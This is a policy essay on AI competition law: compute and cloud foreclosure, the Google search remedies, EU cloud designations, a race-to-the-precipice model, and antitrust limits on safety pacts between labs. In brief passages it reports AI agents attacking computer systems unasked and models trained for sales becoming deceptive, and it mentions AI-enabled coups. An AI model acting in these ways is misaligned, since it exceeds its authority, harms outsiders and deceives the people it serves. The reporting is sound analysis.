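Vertical integration can be defended as efficient. The company's own model team avoids the markup of 30, so the company can profitably charge its users less. It can also design chips, data centres and models to suit one another. US and EU authorities count such savings in a merger's favour if the merger is needed to achieve them, the firms can prove them, and customers will benefit. In the example, a higher margin on compute strengthens this defence and makes it more expensive to refuse to supply rivals. The danger to rivals is greatest where renting out compute earns little and selling models earns a lot.

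These tests come from merger law, in which an authority predicts what a firm will do. Once a firm is integrated, US law gives it considerable freedom. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist usually has no duty to deal with its rivals. The main exception comes from a 1985 case about ski passes and applies to a firm that ends a profitable arrangement to harm a competitor. The invented cloud company could probably turn away a new lab lawfully in the US, even if it hoped to gain many customers by doing so. EU law is stricter. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court ruled that a dominant firm that has opened a platform to outside developers may break the law by keeping a rival's app off it, even if the app could survive elsewhere.

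### What the market studies feared

The UK made the most sustained attempt to apply these ideas to AI before anyone had brought a case. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a review, begun in May 2023, of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. That September the authority proposed seven non-binding principles for the market: access to inputs, diversity of models, choice for users, flexibility to switch, fair dealing, transparency and accountability.

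Its tone was more worried by April 2024. An update, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), reduced the principles to six by merging flexibility into choice, and set out three risks:

1. Firms that control compute, data or expertise may restrict access to protect themselves from competition.
2. Firms that are powerful in consumer or business markets may use that position to distort people's choice of AI services.
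3. Partnerships between the main companies may strengthen or extend the power they already have.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had evidence that several firms could shut out rivals. Chips were scarce, and most developers rented compute from large cloud companies or formed partnerships with them. According to press reports, OpenAI offered Google researchers up to $10 million a year. Microsoft was building its AI assistant, Copilot, into Office and Windows, and Google was adding Gemini to its own office software. The CMA also counted more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia.

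The authority had much less evidence that anyone had shut out a rival. On compute, it wrote only that it "would be concerned if" incumbents used their control to shape the market. The count of 90 deals is also a weak measure, because they range from multibillion-dollar investments to distribution agreements. The authority accepted that partnerships may be essential to independent developers. It also counted over 120 foundation models released since the September report, for a known total of more than 330.

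The update's strongest point is that incumbents might want to control AI even if models themselves earned little, because AI could disrupt search, office software and other markets in which they already make their money. In the cloud example, if cutting off the rival lab also protected 10 in search profit for each of the lab's customers, refusal would cost 20 per customer instead of 30, and would be profitable once 25% of customers switched. An authority that looked only at compute and models would underestimate the risk.

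The CMA said it would be more concerned about a partnership if either partner controlled a critical input or an important downstream market, if the models were highly capable, or if one partner gained influence over the other's plans. It promised to use merger control more actively, which led to the Microsoft, Amazon and Google decisions of 2024 and 2025. It has since made AI part of its general market monitoring.

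Studies elsewhere mostly found the same risks. In June 2024 the French competition authority also identified a risk in the industry's dependence on CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips, and suggested that the EU consider designating cloud services that offer access to models. In July 2024 the US, UK and EU authorities issued a joint statement that committed them to common principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice but created no new powers. Japan's Fair Trade Commission said in an October 2024 discussion paper that competitors using AI might align their conduct. In a December 2024 report, the Korean authority also examined how companies collect users' data for training.

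### *US v. Google* and the place of AI in search

The most important US ruling on AI distribution came from a case about internet search. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid more than $26 billion for such placements in 2021. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search, where it handled about 90% of queries. Google had foreclosed rival search engines, in the sense used above, from the users they needed to improve.

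AI became an issue in the case at the remedies stage. No witness at the 2023 trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but by the remedies hearing in spring 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. The judge saw a reason to extend the remedy beyond search, because Google could repeat its strategy by paying phone makers to favour Gemini and had already begun paying Samsung to install the app. But the judge also saw less reason to break Google up, because AI companies had the money and technology to challenge it, which no search engine had had for decades.

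Mehta's decision of September 2025 therefore covers the Gemini app as well as Google Search, the Chrome browser and Google Assistant, although no court had found that Google had a monopoly in AI. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute any of these products. It cannot require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get the Play app store, or tie payments for one app to the placement of another. Its partners must remain free to offer competing AI products. Mehta's final terms, set in December 2025, limit default contracts to one year, which gives rivals a regular chance to bid.

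Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index data and some records of how users interact with results. For a limited period, it must sell them search results too. This could help AI companies, since a chatbot that answers questions about current events needs a good index of the web. The order doesn't require Google to share its ranking algorithms or advertising data.

Judge Mehta refused most of the government's larger requests. He did not order Google to sell Chrome, provide for a sale of Android if other remedies failed, or require phones to show users a menu of search engines. Google may also keep paying for default placement as long as the contract is not exclusive. Mehta feared that banning these payments would hurt the companies that receive them, such as the maker of Firefox. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues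 that this remedy and the one in the separate case on Google's advertising technology are too weak for the offences. Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break up the company in that second case in September 2026. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

The criticism is strongest on payments. A one-year contract helps a rival only if the rival can outbid Google, whose search profits came partly from the old contracts. The states that sued alongside the Justice Department argue in their appeal that Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. AI also gives Google routes to users that the order barely covers. In January 2026 Apple agreed to build its next version of Siri on Gemini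 models, and the order's rules about installing apps do not clearly apply to a contract to supply the model behind an assistant.

Both sides have appealed. The federal government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing in its brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In the trial court, they are still arguing over what the order means in practice. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching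 With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the enforcers want measures beyond what the judge intended.

### Switching and licensing in the cloud

Cloud regulators have focused on customers who can't easily switch providers. The CMA's market investigation concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well. AWS and Microsoft each had up to 40% of UK cloud spending, and fewer than 1% of customers switched providers in a year. Customers who wanted to leave faced fees for moving their data out and had to rewrite software that depended on one provider's tools. A low switching rate could also mean that customers are satisfied, so the finding depends more on these barriers than on the switching rate.

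The authority's other main finding was that Microsoft charges more for Windows Server and its database software, which many businesses run, when customers use them on AWS or Google's cloud than on its own. This is partial foreclosure, because rivals can still get the software, but only on terms that make their clouds less attractive. DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reported that the next step would be strategic market status investigations of AWS and Microsoft.

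The designation now closest to completion is Microsoft's. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft strategic market status for its business software "ecosystem", and the CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the case concerns barriers to switching, the bundling of products and the position of rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Those rivals are much less useful to a business if they can't read its email and documents, however good their models are.

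Businesses have largely supported the plan. Twenty-five organisations backed designation (Adshead, 2026, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*), and the Open Cloud Coalition put the annual cost to the UK public sector at £60 million. This estimate needs some caution because the coalition's members include Google, which competes with Microsoft in both cloud computing and office software.

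Progress on the cloud itself has been slower. On the day of the Microsoft proposal, the CMA said AWS and Microsoft could do more about the remaining barriers to switching clouds and using several at once, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). An opinion article in Computer Weekly, *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, had argued in June that only enforceable commitments would work, because large technology companies often find ways around regulators' instructions.

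The EU went further in November 2025, when the European Commission opened two inquiries into whether AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, and a third into whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. Neither service met the Act's numerical thresholds, which rely partly on user counts and fit a social network better than a cloud provider, but the Commission can still designate a service that is an important gateway with an entrenched position. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites high switching costs and lock-in, and reports that AI tools and partnerships have become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud.

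The European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services for tighter competition rules on 8 December 2026, and the companies have six months to comply (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*). AWS says it will appeal. Microsoft objects that the Commission ignored Google's growing power. Google is still the smaller competitor in cloud infrastructure, but the objection has some merit in AI, where Google owns more compute than anyone else.

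In June, Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules* explained that the duties include limits on self-preferencing (favouring one's own products) and requirements on interoperability and data portability. These duties should make it easier for a customer to store data in one cloud and use a model in another, but they do little for a lab that can't get enough chips. The Act's duty to offer access on fair terms applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, so a cloud gatekeeper has no general obligation to sell compute. The third inquiry could lead to changes in the duties.

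The Act also applies to AI through services the Commission designated earlier. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival assistants use the Android features that Gemini uses. It is also considering the terms on which chatbot providers may receive the search data that the Act requires Google to share.

### Other cases

Several other disputes test the same theories at different layers of the AI supply chain. Most of the public evidence is complaints, press reports or preliminary findings.

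| Authority or claimant | Target | Theory of harm | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | Nvidia | Nvidia penalises buyers that also use rival chips and makes switching difficult | Investigation, reported since 2024 |
| French competition authority | Nvidia | Customers depend on CUDA, and Nvidia could exploit this in its prices and supply terms | Raid in September 2023; press reported planned charges in July 2024 |
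| China's market regulator | Nvidia | Nvidia broke conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, September 2025 |
| Korea Fair Trade Commission, after complaints by Qualcomm | Arm | Arm restricts access to its designs as it moves into making chips itself | Inspection of Arm's Seoul office reported in November 2025 |
| Italian authority and European Commission | Meta | WhatsApp's business terms exclude rival AI assistants and leave Meta's own | Italian interim order, December 2025; Commission proposed interim measures, February 2026 |
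| xAI | Apple and OpenAI | ChatGPT's exclusive place in Siri and the App Store's rankings keep out rival chatbots | Suit filed in Texas, August 2025; judge declined to dismiss it that autumn |

The WhatsApp dispute fits the three tests best. Meta controls the app, has its own assistant to promote, and changed its terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots. The effect on competition is still in question because people can reach ChatGPT without WhatsApp. In the Nvidia cases, incentive is harder to show. Nvidia earns most of its money from selling chips, so it would gain little by weakening the labs that buy them, but a great deal by keeping those labs from using AMD or Google chips instead.

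### US enforcement under Biden and Trump

The new administration in January 2025 changed US AI policy more than it changed the major cases. Biden's appointees, Lina Khan at the FTC and Jonathan Kanter at the Justice Department, treated AI as a priority in itself, ordering the study of cloud partnerships and signing the joint statement with Europe. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden" AI innovation, and in August he revoked Biden's 2021 executive order on competition. The Justice Department had already dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments. But it still sought sweeping penalties against Google, including a sale of Chrome, as CBS News' *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today* reported in April 2025. The FTC continued its case against Meta, and the 2023 merger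 guidelines stayed in force. Results have been poor under both presidents. By September 2026 the agencies had failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, and trials against Amazon and Apple were still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

### The case against acting early

Sceptics think that intervening before harm appears can itself damage competition. Frank Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) makes the classic argument that courts should err on the side of permission. If a court wrongly permits a monopoly, high prices attract new firms that eventually undermine it, whereas a precedent that wrongly forbids a useful practice stops every firm from using it, and no market process corrects the mistake.

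Developments in AI give the argument some support. ChatGPT became a serious challenger to Google while Google's default contracts were still in force. After the UK raised concerns in 2024, the number of model developers rose and prices fell sharply, according to OECD figures.

Access duties can also discourage investment. Suppose the invented cloud company's margin of 30 on each unit must pay for a data centre that costs 25 per unit to build. If a regulator makes it share capacity with rivals at a margin of 20, the company will keep running the existing data centre but has no reason to build another. The rivals also have less reason to build their own. Lower investment would do serious harm during a shortage of compute. This is a better argument against forced supply than against rules on switching or exclusive contracts, because those rules leave the company free to set its price.

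Easterbrook's argument depends on new firms being able to enter, and foreclosure can keep them out. The more control an incumbent has over compute or distribution, the less a court can rely on the market to correct a mistaken decision not to intervene. ChatGPT succeeded despite Google's defaults partly because OpenAI had Microsoft's money and data centres, support that a lab cut off by its cloud provider would lack.

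Waiting for proof can also take years. The first remedies decision against Google came almost five years after the government sued, and the appeals are still undecided. A lab that lost its compute today would probably not survive a case that long, and even if it survived and won, its models would be several generations out of date.

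## Safety agreements between labs, and the effect of competition on safety

Competition law protects rivalry because customers usually gain from it, but many people who work on AI safety regard rivalry between frontier labs as a danger. A lab that tests a model for another month loses a month of sales and perhaps its lead, while most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people. Each lab may therefore take fewer precautions than it would if it knew its rivals would do the same. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls this a collective action problem. Labs could try to solve it by agreeing on precautions, but agreements between competitors to hold back their products are a main target of section 1 of the Sherman Act.

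### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses this argument mathematically. In its model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and only the first one built matters.

- Each team has a fixed capability, *x*.
- It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins.
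- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are equally capable, know it, and have enmity of 0.5, meaning each values its rival's win half as much as its own. If both choose safety of 0.8, each wins half the time and can expect 0.8 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5) = 0.6. A team that cuts its safety to 0.79 is certain to win and can expect 0.79. Its rival can then expect 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.395, so the rival cuts its own safety to 0.78. The undercutting continues until both teams take no precautions and disaster is certain. If both had maintained complete safety, each could have expected 0.75.

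A team with a larger lead can take more precautions without being overtaken. If it is ahead by *d* and the enmity between the teams is *e*, it can choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

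More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is then likely to have a closer rival. If capabilities fall at random across a range, the leader's average lead over the next team is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. But when teams know only their own capability and enmity between them is low, adding a third team can reduce the danger, because the winner will probably be more capable and can take more care and still win.

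In the model, teams take the most care when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose two teams have enmity of 0.5 and capabilities somewhere between 0 and 0.5. If neither team knows either capability, both choose safety of 0.5. If they know both capabilities, the leader's safety averages about 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. Labs that shared their capability results without agreeing on precautions could therefore make a race more dangerous.

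### Does competition make labs less careful?

The model assumes that precautions bring a lab no commercial benefit, but in practice a bank won't buy an AI model that leaks its data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes a "race to the top" in hiring in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei benefits if people believe this account, though he accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real".

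Studies of other industries suggest that competition's effect on safety depends on what customers want. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, found that vehicle inspection stations in New York passed more cars on emissions when they had more competitors. Drivers wanted to pass, and the pollution harmed other people. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, found the opposite effect in English hospitals. Once patients could choose between hospitals at fixed prices, death rates fell more where competition was stronger. Data leaks are like the hospital case because they harm the buyer, while help with building a biological weapon is closer to the emissions case because the buyer wants it and others are harmed.

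Liability can make a lab pay for harm to outsiders. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a lab worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the lab expects to pay only $10 billion.

The assumption of a single winner also looks too strong for today's market, where eight developers share the OECD's economic frontier and second place can be lucrative. It would be more realistic if the intelligence feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe let one lab pull away from the others.

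Removing rivals has its own dangers. A lab without rivals would have time for precautions but nobody to expose its mistakes, and it might hold great power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to seize control of a state. Rivals can also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. However, the International Center for Law & Economics notes that they tested only models already on the market.

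Competition from China limits how much time a safety agreement among US labs could gain. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, testified that the US lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In the race model, an agreement among US labs could therefore extend the leader's margin from weeks to months, but no further. Whether that is enough depends on how long safety research takes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the slowdown will need to last many years, which would probably require a deal with China.

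There is little direct evidence of how competition affects safety at the labs. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. That month it also revised its safety framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

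These cases show that labs cite competition when they loosen their rules, but not how the same labs would have behaved without rivals. Comparing labs doesn't isolate the effect of competition either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025 graded seven companies from C+ down to F, so companies in the same race differ widely, but even the best did poorly. *Moloch's Bargain* (Batu El and James Zou, 2025) provides more direct evidence of cause and effect. When language models were trained to win over simulated customers, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. The experiment is evidence of what competition for customers rewards in a model, but only indirect evidence of how a lab's managers decide when to release one.

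### What antitrust law allows

US courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm. The defendants then try to show a benefit, such as a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, are normally illegal *per se*, meaning the court doesn't consider the reasons for them.

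| Agreement between labs | Legal risk in the US | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Low; rule of reason | Exchanging prices, costs or release plans |
| Common testing standards | Low to moderate; rule of reason | Using the standard to exclude a rival, or promising not to sell models that fail |
| Joint pause | High; possibly illegal *per se* | Binding commitments and penalties for leaving |
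| Cap on capability | High; possibly illegal *per se* | No end date, and no link to a specific danger |

Agreements to pause development create the hardest conflict between safety and competition law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other labs stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but the labs have little reason to trust each other to do so. If the labs sign a pausing agreement, a court could treat it as a limit on output. Separate contracts with a common auditor fall between these two options, though one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. Notification, verification and penalties make a pause more credible, but they also help a plaintiff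 prove that an agreement exists.

Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence because of *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society's ethics code barred competitive bidding, and the society argued that competing on price would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so a defendant couldn't argue that competition itself was harmful. A lab could still argue that common tests improve competition by letting customers compare risks they can't judge themselves, but that argument is much stronger for a testing standard than for a pause.

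Labs may jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court protected such lobbying in *Noerr* (1961) and *Pennington* (1965), but the protection doesn't cover a private agreement that the labs carry out in the meantime. Informal approval from officials doesn't protect such an agreement either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies defended their buying programme by arguing that federal officials had known of and approved it, and they lost.

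A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can still sue for three times their losses. Reviews often take months, according to Just Security. In 2020, however, the antitrust agencies promised to answer Covid-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

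A pause would be no easier to justify under EU law. Article 101's prohibition specifically covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. The case differs from a safety pause because the firms had withheld an environmental benefit, but it shows that the Commission will punish an agreement about the pace of technology. Article 101 exempts beneficial agreements only if they also go no further than necessary and leave substantial competition. A testing standard open to every developer could meet those conditions, but a pause by all the leading labs would have difficulty meeting the competition condition.

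### The dispute of 2026

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law, with a matching bill in the House. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had already secured a narrow exemption in a version of the annual defence bill.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, made the issue much more prominent. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each lab, having labs in democracies coordinate on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and then seeking a global agreement. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust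 laws* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes his statement that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably that day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

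FTC chairman Ferguson said on 15 September that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry, though he called this his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, the Trump administration was calling the exemption request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

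On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggested defining the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The plan looks more like a safety standard than a fixed cap would, because its limits are tied to safeguards, but it would still be an agreement between competitors on how good their products may become.

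### *Buist v. Anthropic*

By then four subscribers to the labs' chatbots had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September, seeking triple damages and an injunction on behalf of paying subscribers across the country. No ruling has yet been reported on whether the case can go ahead. To win, the plaintiffs need to prove an agreement, an unreasonable restraint of trade and an injury.

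The plaintiffs say the labs made the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. The complaint cites no internal documents, and it treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk. But the executives could praise a rival's proposal without promising to follow it, and the public statements set no pace, date or penalty. The plaintiffs' strongest evidence is probably OpenAI's admission of several weeks of joint work, though that work could have been on tests or security.

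The alleged restraint is a slower rate of improvement. If the court treated this as a limit on output, the labs' motives would hardly matter, and the complaint doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. It would be difficult to show that any lab slowed down because of an agreement. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and extra testing would be lawful if each lab chose it independently.

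Injury is the weakest element of the subscribers' case. They say a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they sued six days after the essay, which left little time for anyone to lose anything. To calculate damages, they would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the slowdown. An injunction is a more realistic aim, because it requires only a threatened loss.

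### Exemption, guidance or binding rules

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Schiff and Banks, would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and assistance on listed risks, such as AI-assisted weapons, loss of human control and theft of models by China. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing, though they would not need its approval. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the action served another purpose. The government could still seek an injunction against cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall.

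Schnabel and Crane, who helped develop the proposal, argue in Just Security that only legislation can protect labs from private and state lawsuits. They cite cybersecurity, where the agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014 but Congress still needed to pass an exemption in 2015. They also say that uncertainty about antitrust law has already kept members of the Frontier Model Forum from discussing how to counter distillation, the training of a model on a rival's outputs.

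This is a good case for protecting information-sharing, but the provision on delays is harder to defend. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts applies only to the information-sharing part. The bill also keeps companies' notices of planned delays secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn of them. And the test of purpose may be too strict to reassure the labs, since a pause that reduces danger also protects the leading lab's position. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

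*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. There is some historical support for these objections. In 1969 the Justice Department sued US carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay the technology.

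The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects responses from antitrust specialists from November. Most rejected an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and doesn't say how many people answered. One respondent warned that agencies shouldn't trade competition for safety at all, given the *Professional Engineers* case. The agencies could still make clear in guidance that sharing threat information and test methods is lawful. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026.

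Binding public rules are a better way to slow AI development than private agreements between labs. Felstead notes that labs that comply with a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. A law would also cover labs that refused to join a private agreement. A private group has few lawful ways to punish a member that breaks its promise, and asking cloud companies to cut off that member's compute could be an illegal boycott. Amodei now proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Such rules could burden smaller developers, and Congress may take years to agree on them. Until it does, each lab can adopt and publish its own precautions, but labs can't promise one another to wait without antitrust risk.
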